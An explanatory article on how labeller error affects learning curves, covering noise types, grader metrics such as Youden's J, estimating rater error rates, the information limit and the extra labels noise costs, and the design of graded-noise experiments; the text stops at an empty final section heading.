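# How Labeller Error Changes Learning Curves, and When It Stops a Model from Learning

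## What a labelling error is, and which accuracies to track

Supervised learning trains a model on examples paired with answers, called labels. A radiologist might mark whether a scan shows a tumour, or a crowd worker might type "truck" under a photograph. The training procedure adjusts the model's outputs to match these labels. The people who provide the labels are called labellers, or raters, and they sometimes make mistakes. The training procedure does not distinguish mistaken labels from correct ones, so the model learns from both.

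The damage from labelling errors ranges from almost nothing to a model that gets worse the longer it trains. Anyone planning or judging a training run on imperfect labels therefore needs to know how noisy the labels are, whether that is too noisy for training to help, and what kind of errors they contain. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of automatic graders, Gupta and Joshi (2026) concluded that the structure of an error matters more than how often it occurs.

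### True labels and given labels

Every item has a true label, which may be unknown, and a given label, which is the one in the training set. Label noise is any difference between the two, whatever its cause. *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (Cordeiro and Carneiro, 2020) lists the usual causes: items too poor in quality to judge (such as blurred images), experts' mistakes, disagreement between experts, and recording errors such as accidental clicks.

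The noise rate is the fraction of labels that are wrong. It can vary widely for the same images and workers, depending on how the workers' answers are combined. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid online workers to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, with three workers labelling each image. They treated the original labels as the truth. A single worker's labels were wrong about 18% of the time, and a majority vote of the three reduced that to 9%. When the researchers kept a wrong label wherever any of the three workers had given one, the rate rose to 40%.

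Experiments on label noise often use injected noise, which is error the experimenter adds on purpose. The quoted percentage can be higher than the actual noise rate, depending on how the errors are added. Cordeiro and Carneiro distinguish methods that allow the random replacement label to match the true one from methods that don't. If an experimenter re-draws 40% of the labels at random from all the classes, the noise rate is 36% with ten classes, because a tenth of the re-drawn labels are correct, and 20% with two classes, because half of them are.

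The true label is sometimes partly a matter of convention. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, had five workers check each suspicious label in ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The workers rejected 2,916 labels but settled on a single replacement for only 1,428. For the rest, several labels fitted, none did, or the workers could not agree.

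### Four kinds of label noise

In *Classification with imperfect training labels*, Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018) write the chance of a labelling error as a function of the item and its true class. This is a convenient way to sort the kinds of noise, which differ mainly in what that chance depends on.

Under uniform random noise, every item has the same chance δ of a wrong label, whatever its content or true class. The wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other K − 1 classes, so each has probability δ/(K − 1). At 18% noise over ten classes, a photograph of a truck is labelled "frog" 2% of the time and "automobile" just as often. Real raters rarely make errors this way, and Cordeiro and Carneiro call the pattern unrealistic, but it remains the main baseline in experiments.

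Class-dependent noise varies with the true class. Workers hired by Wei and colleagues confused trucks with automobiles roughly 25–30% of the time, far more often than they confused either with a frog. A transition matrix, which is a table with one row per true class and one column per given label, describes this kind of noise completely.

With item-dependent noise, two items of the same class can have different chances of being mislabelled, usually because one is harder to judge. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, produced such errors by degrading images and having a pool of classifiers label them. In one of their examples, speckle gradually fills the gaps in a handwritten 5 until it looks like an 8, which is not a risk for a cleanly written 5. Wei and colleagues tested their human labels statistically and found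 that the errors depended on the item and not only on its class.

Systematic error recurs on an identifiable kind of item, so a model can learn to predict it. For example, Gupta and Joshi describe a program that checks mathematics answers and accepts those that are off by one whenever the correct value is 10,000 or more. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a study of such errors in automatic graders, defines them similarly, as cases where the grader consistently gives the wrong mark to outputs with a certain property.

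Systematic error is defined by its predictability, not its cause, so it overlaps with class-dependent and item-dependent noise. If some raters read a smudged digit as an 8 and others as a 6, the errors depend on the item but are hardly systematic. In the hundred-class version of the relabelling study, by contrast, the label that workers most often gave to streetcars was wrong. A model trained on those workers' labels will learn the mistake, and more labels from them will not correct it, because the noise rate for streetcars is past the information limit, the point at which labels no longer favour the true answer.

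### Preferences, reward models and automatic graders

A preference label records which of two outputs a rater judged better, typically two answers from a language model to the same request. The label is wrong when the rater picked the worse answer, so it can be treated like any other two-class label with a noise rate.

A reward model learns from many such comparisons to score a single output. Developers then use its scores to train a language model further or to select the best of several outputs, so the raters' mistakes affect the final product indirectly.

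In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model writes several answers to a problem. A program or answer key marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the answers marked right more likely. This needs no human rater, but Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* that such graders still reject some correct answers and accept some incorrect ones.

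### True positives, false positives and Youden's J

Two numbers describe a grader that only accepts or rejects. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers that it accepts. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Youden's J is the difference:

J = TPR − FPR

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) centres its analysis of RLVR on this index, J, which it credits to a 1950 paper by Youden. A perfect grader has J = 1. At J = 0, the grader accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so its marks carry no information. Below zero, it accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

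Gupta and Joshi report error rates for two graders on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives J = 0.90. A language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so its J was 0.838 − 0.336, or about 0.50.

J and the noise rate are different quantities, and it is easy to slide from one to the other. The noise rate also depends on how many of the answers are right in the first place:

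noise rate = (share right) × (1 − TPR) + (share wrong) × FPR

If half the answers are right, about 25% of that language model's marks are wrong. If only a tenth are right, about 32% are wrong, but J is still 0.50. A grader that accepts every answer has a noise rate of only 10% when 90% of answers are right, yet its J is zero and a model can learn nothing from its marks. For two-class labels with uniform random noise at rate η, J is 1 − 2η, which is 0.6 at 20% noise and zero at 50%.

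A grader's overall J can also be well above zero when its J is negative on part of the data. Suppose a grader has J = 0.9 on four-fifths of the problems and J = −0.5 on the remaining fifth. If right answers are equally common in both parts, its overall J is 0.62, even though on that fifth it marks wrong answers as right more often than it does right answers. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) excludes this case by assuming that the two error rates sum to less than one for every item, not just on average.

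### Two kinds of learning curve

A learning curve plots accuracy against some resource. Mohr and van Rijn (2022), in *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning*, distinguish two kinds that look alike but mean different things.

One kind of learning curve plots accuracy against training steps or epochs (complete passes through the data). The training set stays fixed, so the model sees the same items repeatedly, including those with wrong labels. The other kind plots accuracy against the number of labelled examples, and each point comes from a model trained on a set of that size. Viering and Loog (2021) use "learning curve" in this second sense in *The Shape of Learning Curves*.

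Extra training steps bring no new evidence about which labels are wrong, and they may give the model time for memorisation, which means fitting the individual wrong labels. Extra examples do bring new evidence. If a random fifth of the labels are wrong, the correct labels on similar items will eventually outnumber them, but this won't correct a mistake that raters make most of the time on that kind of item. A curve that flattens over training steps is therefore a reason to stop the run, while one that flattens over examples is a reason to stop buying more labels of the same kind.

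### Three accuracies, and the ceiling at 80%

"Accuracy" is ambiguous until one knows which items went into it and which labels served as the answer key. Three versions are worth tracking:

- In-sample accuracy against the given labels: how often the model reproduces the labels in its training set, mistakes included. It is always available.
- In-sample accuracy against the true labels: how often the model is right about the training items. This requires the true labels, so in practice it comes from an experiment with injected noise or from a sample that someone has carefully re-checked.
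- Out-of-sample accuracy: how often the model is right about items that it did not train on, scored against true labels. For most purposes this is the one that counts.

Papers do not always score training and test accuracy against the same kind of labels. *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise* (2024), for instance, explicitly states that it scores training accuracy against noisy labels and test accuracy against true ones. A reader who missed this could misinterpret the gap between the two curves.

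Suppose a two-class training set has 1,000 items, and 200 of them, chosen at random, have the wrong label. A perfect classifier gives the true answer for all 1,000, so it matches the given label on 800 and its accuracy against the given labels is 80%. It could score higher only by giving the wrong answer for some of the mislabelled items. The table compares it with two other models. The last column shows accuracy on new items, measured against labels from the same raters with the same 20% noise rate.

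| Model | In-sample, given labels | In-sample, true labels | Out-of-sample, true labels | New items, same raters' labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect classifier | 80% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Right on 90% of items, errors unrelated to the raters' | 74% | 90% | 90% | 74% |
| Reproduces every training label | 100% | 80% | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

The 74% comes from a short calculation. With two classes, a model agrees with a noisy label either when both are right or when both are wrong. If the true accuracy is A, the noise rate is η and the two sorts of error are unrelated, then

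accuracy against noisy labels = A(1 − η) + (1 − A)η = η + (1 − 2η)A

At 20% noise, the measured accuracy is 0.2 + 0.6A, where A is the true accuracy. It cannot exceed 80%, and a ten-point difference in true accuracy shrinks to six points. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, give the general formula for any number of classes. They tested it on handwritten digits with 36% uniform noise, and the measured accuracies lay almost exactly on the predicted line. The formula does not apply to training items once the model has begun to fit their wrong labels. The model in the table's last row reaches 100% by fitting those labels.

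The last column of the table is easy to misread. The same raters labelled any test set held out from a noisy dataset, so a perfect classifier will again score 80% on it. A team whose model is stuck at 79% may conclude that the model has failed when it is nearly perfect.

Published test sets have a milder form of the same problem. Northcutt and colleagues estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3% across ten widely used test sets, from 0.15% for MNIST's digits to about 10% for QuickDraw's sketches. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test for language models. They certified 668 as originally written, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised version. Some of that rise probably comes from clearer questions, since the repairs covered the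 wording as well as the answer key.

A noisy test set may still rank models correctly even when it misstates their accuracy. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) argues that a small noisy set is reliable enough for choosing between models. However, Toner and Storkey prove that choosing by noisy accuracy is guaranteed to be right for every set of models and every dataset only if the noise is uniform and random, at a rate below the information limit. In one of their tests, with 42% class-dependent noise, choosing the depth of a decision tree by its noisy accuracy gave a true accuracy 18% below the best available. On the same data, a neural network's noisy and true accuracies peaked at almost the same epoch, so noisy accuracy can still work in practice when the guarantee doesn't hold.

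Systematic errors are a bigger problem, because they let a model score above the ceiling. If the raters who labelled the test set make the same predictable mistakes as those who labelled the training set, a model that has learned the mistakes is marked correct for repeating them. Northcutt and colleagues found signs of this among the mislabelled items of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, where larger models matched the original, wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and the corrected labels less often. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) found a reward model that agreed with 78% of the wrong labels the audit had detected, compared with 38% for its peers. Land considers this consistent with the model having seen the test data or having been over-tuned to that benchmark.

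## Estimating labellers' error rate and calculating how much noise is too much

Label noise of 20% caps measured accuracy at 80%, but datasets rarely come with a noise rate. Researchers have to estimate it, either by comparing the labels with trusted answers or by comparing the raters with each other. They can then use the estimate to calculate whether training can work at all and how many extra labels it will take.

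### Comparing labels with trusted answers

An organiser can estimate a rater's error rate by mixing planted items, which have known answers, unmarked into the rater's ordinary work and measuring the share the rater gets wrong. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists planted items among the standard quality checks for annotation. The estimate is rough when there are few planted items. If a rater misses 16 out of 100, the standard error is √(0.16 × 0.84 / 100), or 3.7 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 23%. With 400 planted items and the same error share, the range narrows to roughly 12–20%.

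Sorting the misses by true class also gives the rater's transition matrix and, for two classes, Youden's J. But items with undisputed answers tend to be easy, so a rater who misses 5% of them may miss far more of the rest.

Expert re-checking avoids this by taking a random sample of the labels already collected. The expert labels each item without seeing the rater's answer, and the disagreement rate stands in for the error rate. It will usually be a little too high, because the expert makes mistakes as well. With two classes and unrelated errors, a rater with error rate e and an expert with error rate x disagree on a fraction D of the items:

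D = e(1 − x) + x(1 − e)

If the rater is wrong on 16% of items and the expert on 5%, they disagree on 19.4%. Correcting for the expert's errors gives the rater's error rate as e = (D − x)/(1 − 2x), where D is the disagreement rate and x is the expert's error rate. This requires a value for x, so someone has to check the expert's labels too.

A trained model can easily provide an upper bound on the labellers' error rate. With uniform random noise at rate e, measured two-class accuracy cannot exceed 1 − e. If a model matches 79% of the labels on held-out items, the noise rate is at most about 21%. The bound fails when the model has learned the labellers' systematic errors.

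### What agreement between raters implies

Suppose two raters independently answer the same two-choice question, and each is wrong with probability e. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate a is

a = (1 − e)² + e²

and solving for e gives

e = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) quotes an agreement rate of 73% from earlier work in which people compared answers to general instructions. With a = 0.73, each rater's error rate, (1 − √(2a − 1))/2, is about 16%. The paper also quotes 76% agreement for summaries, which would imply an error rate of about 14%.

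The equation has a second solution. Two raters who are each wrong 84% of the time also agree on 73% of questions. The agreement rate alone can't rule this out, so one has to assume that the raters do better than chance.

The assumption that both raters are equally good is easier to drop, provided there is a third rater. For any pair i and j with agreement rate a(i, j),

2a(i, j) − 1 = (1 − 2eᵢ)(1 − 2eⱼ)

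Three pairs of raters give three equations for three unknown error rates. Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For rater 1, (1 − 2e₁)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so e₁ is 10%. The same steps give 20% for rater 2 and 30% for rater 3.

Assuming that raters err independently distorts the estimate more than any other assumption when it is wrong. Suppose both raters pick the wrong answer on a tenth of the comparisons, perhaps because the worse answer is longer and sounds more confident. For overall agreement to be 73%, they must agree on 70% of the remaining comparisons, which implies an error rate of 18.4% there if those errors are independent. The overall noise rate is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.184, or about 27%, while the simple formula gives 16%.

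Another problem is that some questions have no clear answer. Suppose 30% of the comparisons are toss-ups on which raters split evenly, so that two raters agree on half of them. To match the overall agreement rate, they must agree on 83% of the rest, which implies that each rater is wrong on about 9.5% of the comparisons with a clear answer. If we assumed that every toss-up had a true answer, we would count half of those labels as errors and estimate a noise rate of 22%. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, name medical diagnosis, sentiment analysis and artistic evaluation as fields where an objective truth may not exist.

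A 73% agreement rate is thus compatible with noise rates of 16%, 22% and 27%. Finding out which is right requires a sample of trusted answers, because measuring the agreement more precisely can't distinguish between them.

### The Dawid-Skene model

Dawid and Skene's 1979 model is the usual way to handle many raters and many classes. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), they wanted to recover patients' true responses from recorded answers. The model assumes that each item has a hidden true class, that each rater has their own transition matrix, called a confusion matrix, and that raters' errors are independent of each other given the true class.

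Neither the true classes nor the matrices are known at the start, but either would be easy to estimate from the other. The procedure, a form of expectation-maximisation (EM), therefore alternates between them:

1. Guess the true label of every item, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true. Count how common each class is, and how often each rater gave each answer for each class. This produces the confusion matrices.
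3. For every item, work out the probability of each class. Multiply the class's frequency by the probability that each rater would have given the answer they did, then rescale the results to sum to one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the probabilities as fractional counts, until the numbers settle.

Suppose one rater marks a scan "tumour" and two others mark it "clear". The two classes are equally common, and whatever the true class, the first rater is wrong 10% of the time and the others are each wrong 30% of the time. The first answer multiplies the odds of a tumour by 0.9/0.1 = 9. Each of the others multiplies them by 0.3/0.7. The final odds are about 1.65 to 1, or a 62% chance of a tumour, although a majority vote would label the scan "clear".

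The procedure estimates both labels and error rates without any trusted answers, but it needs a lot of data. With K classes, each rater has K(K − 1) free error probabilities, so with 50 raters and ten classes there are 4,500 to estimate. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, the minimum number of annotations is proportional to the number of raters times K².

Two raters are too few to estimate error rates from their answers alone, even with two classes. There are five unknowns (two error rates for each rater and the frequency of one class), but the four possible pairs of answers give only three independent frequencies. With three raters, there are seven unknowns and seven independent frequencies. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the model to only two raters, both language models, and used 400 trusted human labels to set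 the starting values.

EM can also converge to a poor solution. *Online Crowdsourcing* (2015) points out that EM is guaranteed to reach only a stationary point, where no small adjustment improves the fit but a very different solution might. Later methods based on tensor decomposition have guarantees that they can recover the model, according to *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021).

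However, no algorithm fixes the model's assumptions. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states that the model assumes each rater behaves the same way throughout and that errors are independent given the true label. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) adds that the model does not account for some items being harder than others. When most raters mislabel streetcars in the same way, step 1 records the wrong label as true, and step 2 then lowers the estimated reliability of the few raters who labelled them correctly.

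### Why preference raters need so many checks

Preference labels are especially hard to check, because so many comparisons are close. Liu and colleagues modelled a rater who judges a share q of the comparisons carefully and chooses at random between the two options on the rest. Such a rater mislabels (1 − q)/2 of the comparisons that have a clear answer, so a rater who is careful 80% of the time has a 10% noise rate on them. They then asked how many labels an expert must inspect to tell a careful rater from a careless one.

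Their answer is a lower bound that applies to any test, even one given the share of people who would prefer each answer. They calculated it for four preference datasets. On three of them (PKU, Helpsteer and Ultra), it took between 100 and 500 inspected labels per rater to bring the combined chance of accusing a careful rater and clearing a careless one down to a reasonable level. Skywork took far fewer because most of its comparisons have an obvious winner. These counts are approximate because the preference probabilities were partly estimates from existing preference models.

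The reason is visible in the formula for how often a rater agrees with the expert. If a careful rater prefers the first answer with probability p, and the expert does so with probability pₑ, then

chance of agreement = ½ + 2q(p − ½)(pₑ − ½)

When both probabilities are 90%, a fully careful rater agrees with the expert 82% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of items agrees 75.6% of the time. Telling these two raters apart with a 5% chance of error in each direction takes about 440 checks, by a standard sample-size calculation. When both probabilities are 60%, the agreement rates are 52% and 51.6%, and the number of checks rises to around 170,000.

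Liu and colleagues imagine a rater who produces 1,000 labels a week. To assess the rater weekly, experts would have to re-check several hundred of those labels, and a company that could afford this might as well have the experts do the labelling.

An alternative to checking raters against trusted answers is to show them some items twice and count how often their two answers match. A rater who flips a coin matches half the time, while a careful rater should nearly always match, even on comparisons where other people disagree. If careful raters repeat their answer 95% of the time, the same calculation gives about 110 duplicated items. This method detects carelessness well but tests competence poorly, because a rater who makes the same mistake twice passes, so it cannot replace trusted answers when the items have correct answers.

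### The information limit

With an estimate in hand, one can ask whether the labels are still worth learning from. Consider a large group of similar items that share a true class. If the labels are flipped at random with probability e, the right label makes up a share 1 − e of the group and the wrong one a share e. As long as e is below one half, the right label is the more common, and with enough items a model can find it. At exactly one half the labels say nothing. Beyond that, more data makes a model more confident of the wrong answer. (Reversing every label would fix this, but one would have to know from some other source that the labels were past one half.)

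For K classes the right label needs only to be the most common one, and it can be that without being a majority. Under uniform noise, each of the K − 1 wrong labels has a share e/(K − 1), so the condition is

1 − e > e/(K − 1), which simplifies to e < 1 − 1/K

If errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes, the information limit is 90% wrong labels for ten classes and 99% for a hundred. If all the errors go to a single wrong class, the condition is 1 − e > e, where e is the error rate, and the limit falls to 50%. If half of them go to one class, the limit is 67%, provided no other wrong class gets more. Judging how close a dataset is to its limit therefore requires both the noise rate and the share of errors that go to the most common wrong label.

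The two classes may also have different error rates. Suppose a rater misses 60% of tumours and wrongly reports a tumour in 10% of clear scans. J is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so the labels carry information. The rater is four times as likely to write "tumour" when there is one as when there isn't. The labels carry no information only when J is zero, which happens when the two error rates sum to one. One of the two rates may therefore exceed one half, as Diochnos (2026) notes in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*.

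A model trained in the ordinary way would still miss every tumour here, because it predicts the most likely label, which is "clear" even for scans with a tumour. The remedy is to lower the threshold for reporting one. This rater writes "tumour" on 40% of scans that have one and 10% of those that don't, so the model should report a tumour whenever its predicted probability of that label is above the midpoint, 25%. Calculating this threshold requires both error rates, which is a good reason to estimate them separately.

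### How many extra labels noise costs

Below the information limit, more data can overcome noise. In 1988, Angluin and Laird worked out how much data this takes for two classes with uniform random label flips, and Diochnos gives a modern version of the proof.

In an idealized setting, training chooses from a finite list of classification rules, one of which is always right. It picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. The perfect rule disagrees with a share e of the labels, and a rule that is truly wrong on a share ε of items disagrees with a share e + (1 − 2e)ε. As with measured accuracy, noise multiplies the gap between the two rules by 1 − 2e, which is J. At 45% noise, a rule that is wrong on 10% of items disagrees with 46% of the labels, one percentage point more than the perfect rule.

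To avoid picking a bad rule, one needs enough labels to measure every rule's disagreement rate to within half the gap. The precision of a measured rate improves with the square root of the sample size, so a gap half as wide takes four times as many labels. With N candidate rules and an acceptable chance of failure f, the following number of labels m is enough:

m ≥ 2 ln(2N/f) / (ε²(1 − 2e)²)

Labeller error changes the number of labels needed only by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the error rate. If raters have equal and independent errors, (1 − 2e)² equals 2a − 1, where a is the rate at which they agree, so the factor can be calculated from agreement alone. At 73% agreement, it is 1/0.46, or about 2.2 times as many labels as would be needed without errors.

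| Noise rate | J | Agreement between two such raters | Labels needed, as a multiple of the number at zero noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.68 | 73% | 2.2 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 68% | 2.8 |
| 30% | 0.40 | 58% | 6.3 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 52% | 25 |
| 45% | 0.10 | 50.5% | 100 |

The number of labels needed climbs steeply as noise nears the limit. Going from 16% to 20% noise raises it by about a quarter, while going from 40% to 45% quadruples it. For a million candidate rules, with ε and f both at 5%, the formula gives about 14,000 labels before the noise factor is applied, 39,000 at 20% noise and 1.4 million at 45%.

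Those absolute numbers are conservative. Laird later found a bound that grows with 1/ε rather than 1/ε². For an infinite set of rules, a measure of the set's complexity replaces ln N. The formula is of little use for predicting how many labels a large neural network needs. The noise factor is more useful as a guide to how much a given amount of random error multiplies the number of labels needed.

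The formula works with any upper bound on e below one half, and Diochnos describes Angluin and Laird's method for finding one from the labels. The method starts with a guess of 1/4, then moves to 3/8, 7/16 and so on, taking a fresh, larger sample each time. It stops when the best rule's disagreement rate is far enough below the current guess. With a true noise rate of 20%, it would normally reject 1/4, because the disagreement rate at that stage must be below 12.5%, and accept 3/8. That bound is safe, but it requires many more examples than the true rate would, since the noise factor is 16 at 3/8 and 2.8 at 20%. Re-checking a few hundred labels would usually be more efficient.

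### When errors are not spread evenly

Under Massart noise, the chance of a wrong label can vary between items but never exceeds a fixed limit below one half. The perfect rule still disagrees with the fewest labels, but noise can change the ranking of imperfect rules. Suppose rule A is wrong on 10% of items, and those items all have clean labels, while rule B is wrong on 15%, and those items all have 40% noise. A's mistakes raise its disagreement rate 10 percentage points above the perfect rule's. B's mistakes raise its rate by only 0.15 × (1 − 2 × 0.4), or 3 points, so B disagrees with fewer labels than A despite making more mistakes.

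Finding a good rule in reasonable computing time is also harder. For rules that separate two classes with a straight boundary, Diochnos cites an efficient algorithm that finds a rule whose error rate against the noisy labels is guaranteed to be at most the noise ceiling plus a small margin. If a tenth of the items have 20% noise and the rest have none, a perfect rule would disagree with 2% of the labels, but the guarantee allows disagreement with just over 20%.

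In malicious noise, an adversary causes the errors instead of chance. In the mildest version, the adversary gets access to each label with probability e and can flip it or leave it correct. The Angluin-Laird formula still holds, because the adversary's only extra freedom compared with random noise is to leave some labels correct. Each label left correct removes one disagreement from the perfect rule's count and at most one from any other rule's, so if the perfect rule has the fewest disagreements under random noise, it still has the fewest here.

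An adversary who can choose which labels to change is much more dangerous. The adversary can make the trained model wrong on 10% of items by flipping just over half the labels on a kind of item that makes up 10% of the data, or just over 5% of all labels. Diochnos works through a case of this kind. Human raters can unintentionally do the same damage at the same overall noise rate if their mistakes fall mainly on one kind of item.

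If the adversary can replace the items as well as the labels, the tolerable noise rate drops below ε/(1 + ε), where ε is the acceptable error rate. Keeping error under 5%, for example, requires less than 4.8% noise. In the proof, a rare kind of item makes up a share ε of the data. The adversary adds copies of it with the opposite label until both labels are equally common, and then no amount of data can show which is right.

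### Learning from labels that are 89% wrong

In the best-known demonstration of how much random noise a model can withstand, *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept a set of correctly labelled images and added more and more copies with labels drawn at random from all the classes. With 100 random labels for each clean one on MNIST's ten digits, only 11 labels in every 101 are correct, because a tenth of the random ones are right by chance. The noise rate is therefore 89%, just below the 90% limit.

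A four-layer convolutional network, a standard design for images, still reached 91% accuracy on a clean test set. On CIFAR-10, a 101-layer network trained with ten random labels for each clean one (82% noise) reached 85%. On ImageNet, an 18-layer network trained with five random labels for each clean one (83% noise) had the right class among its top five guesses 70% of the time.

The result depends on having many labels. Rolnick and colleagues varied the number of clean labels on MNIST and found a critical number below which training failed and above which accuracy soon levelled off. To reach 90% accuracy, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels (22,000 labels in total) when there were ten random labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 clean labels (510,000 in total) when there were 50.

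These totals fit the inverse-square rule fairly well, even though Angluin and Laird's theorem covers only two classes. With α random labels per clean one, the share of the right label exceeds that of each wrong label by 1/(1 + α), which corresponds to J. Under the rule, the total should grow by a factor of (51/11)², or 21.5, as α rises from 10 to 50, and it grew by a factor of about 23.

In another test on MNIST, they kept the ratio at 20 random labels per clean one but gradually shifted the random labels towards particular wrong classes, until the most common wrong label was as frequent as the right one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until almost the end of that shift. It made little difference whether the favoured wrong classes were easily confused with the right one, hardly ever confused with it, or chosen at random, though accuracy was slightly lower when they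 were chosen at random. The information limit predicts this, since the right label only has to be more common than any wrong one.

Labelling quality still matters. The experiment added random labels to a fixed set of clean ones, but when a team has a fixed budget, each wrong label takes the place of a clean one. A team that could afford 60,000 labels would have only about 600 clean ones at the 100-to-1 ratio, far below the critical number. Rolnick and colleagues point out that clean labels always did better than the same quantity of noisy ones. The label errors in their experiment also never depended on the individual image, so it doesn't include groups of items that raters consistently get wrong.

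### The practical limit

The information limit depends only on the labels. The practical limit, the noise level at which training stops helping with the data and method at hand, is lower and also depends on many other factors, including the model. With 100 random labels per clean one, the convolutional network reached 91% accuracy, while a perceptron, the simplest kind of network, reached about 40%.

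Training settings also affect how much noise a model can tolerate. Rolnick and colleagues found that larger batches (the groups of examples that a network processes before each adjustment) made a network more robust to noise. They attribute this to the effects of random labels roughly cancelling out within a batch, while those of correct labels add up. They also found that noisier data required a lower learning rate, meaning smaller adjustments. A model that fails to learn from noisy labels at settings tuned for clean ones may therefore succeed at other settings.

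More data does not always close the gap between the two limits. Cannings and colleagues simulated two overlapping classes, one nine times as common as the other, and flipped 30% of the labels at random. As the sample grew, two flexible methods, nearest neighbours and support vector machines, came close to the best possible error rate of 7%. Linear discriminant analysis does very well on this problem with clean labels, but with the flipped labels its error rate stayed above 7% however large the sample was. Its formula uses the class frequencies, and the flips make the rare class look more common than it is.

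Computing time can also be the obstacle. A parity rule, which depends on whether the number of ones among certain inputs is odd or even, is easy to learn from clean examples. With random label noise, a modest number of examples is still enough according to the Angluin-Laird formula, but nobody knows an efficient way to find the rule. Diochnos notes that most researchers believe the problem is hard, and that several encryption schemes rely on it being hard.

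For an ordinary two-class problem with random errors, the noise factor gives a first estimate of the practical limit. Suppose a trial on clean labels shows that the model needs n₀ of them to reach the target accuracy, and the budget allows n noisy ones. Setting n/n₀ equal to 1/(1 − 2e)² gives the highest tolerable noise rate:

e = (1 − √(n₀/n)) / 2

If 10,000 clean labels are enough, then 50,000 labels are enough with up to about 28% noise, and 250,000 with up to 40%. Both figures assume that the method can benefit from the extra labels and that errors are not concentrated on particular kinds of item.

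## Running a graded-noise experiment and reading the training curves

The noise factor only estimates the practical limit, while a graded-noise experiment measures it directly. The experimenter trains the same model on several copies of one dataset, each with a higher noise rate than the last, and compares the learning curves:

1. Set aside a test set with labels that experts have checked, and a separate validation set for choosing settings and the stopping point.
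2. Make copies of the training set at several noise rates, such as 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, plus a control copy with completely random labels.
3. Keep either the total number of labels or the number of correct labels the same in every copy.
4. Tune the learning rate separately for each copy.
5. Train on each copy several times with different random seeds.
6. After every epoch, record in-sample accuracy against the given labels, in-sample accuracy against the true labels, and out-of-sample accuracy against the true labels.

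### Making the noisy copies

The simplest way to make the copies is to give every item a random number between 0 and 1 and one randomly chosen wrong label. The copy with noise rate e uses the wrong label for every item whose number is below e. Each copy then contains all the errors of the cleaner copies, so differences between the curves depend less on which items happen to be mislabelled.

Few teams start with perfectly clean labels. With two classes and an existing noise rate e₀, flipping a random share f of the labels gives a total noise rate of e₀ + f − 2e₀f. To reach a target rate e, the experimenter therefore flips

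f = (e − e₀)/(1 − 2e₀)

Raising the noise from 16% to 30% means flipping about 21% of the labels. Flipping can't lower the noise below 16%, so testing lower levels requires someone to correct labels.

The control copy needs labels drawn from all the classes, including the right one. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) trained a small network on MNIST's ten digits with every label replaced by a wrong one. Its test accuracy was 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing, because a label that is always wrong still rules out one class. With labels drawn from all ten classes, accuracy was 10.1%.

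### Total labels or correct labels

Suppose a team has 10,000 correct labels and wants to test 40% noise. If it keeps the total constant, it turns 4,000 of them into errors. Accuracy then falls both because the model has fewer correct examples and because it trains on wrong ones. If the team keeps the number of correct labels constant, it adds about 6,700 wrongly labelled items to the 10,000, and any fall in accuracy comes from the errors alone. Rolnick and colleagues used this second design, which is partly why their networks performed well despite so much noise.

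Keeping the total number of labels constant better suits a team with a fixed labelling budget. To test whether noisy data is worth adding to clean data it already has, a team can keep the number of correct labels constant instead.

When the total number of labels is constant, adding wrong labels also means having fewer correct ones. The team can separate the two effects with one extra run that trains on the 6,000 correct labels alone. Suppose accuracy is 92% with 10,000 correct labels, 90% with 6,000, and 84% with those 6,000 plus 4,000 wrong ones. Losing the 4,000 correct labels then lowers accuracy by two points, and adding the wrong ones lowers it by another six. The team could therefore gain at most six points by finding and deleting every error.

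### Settings, seeds and measurements

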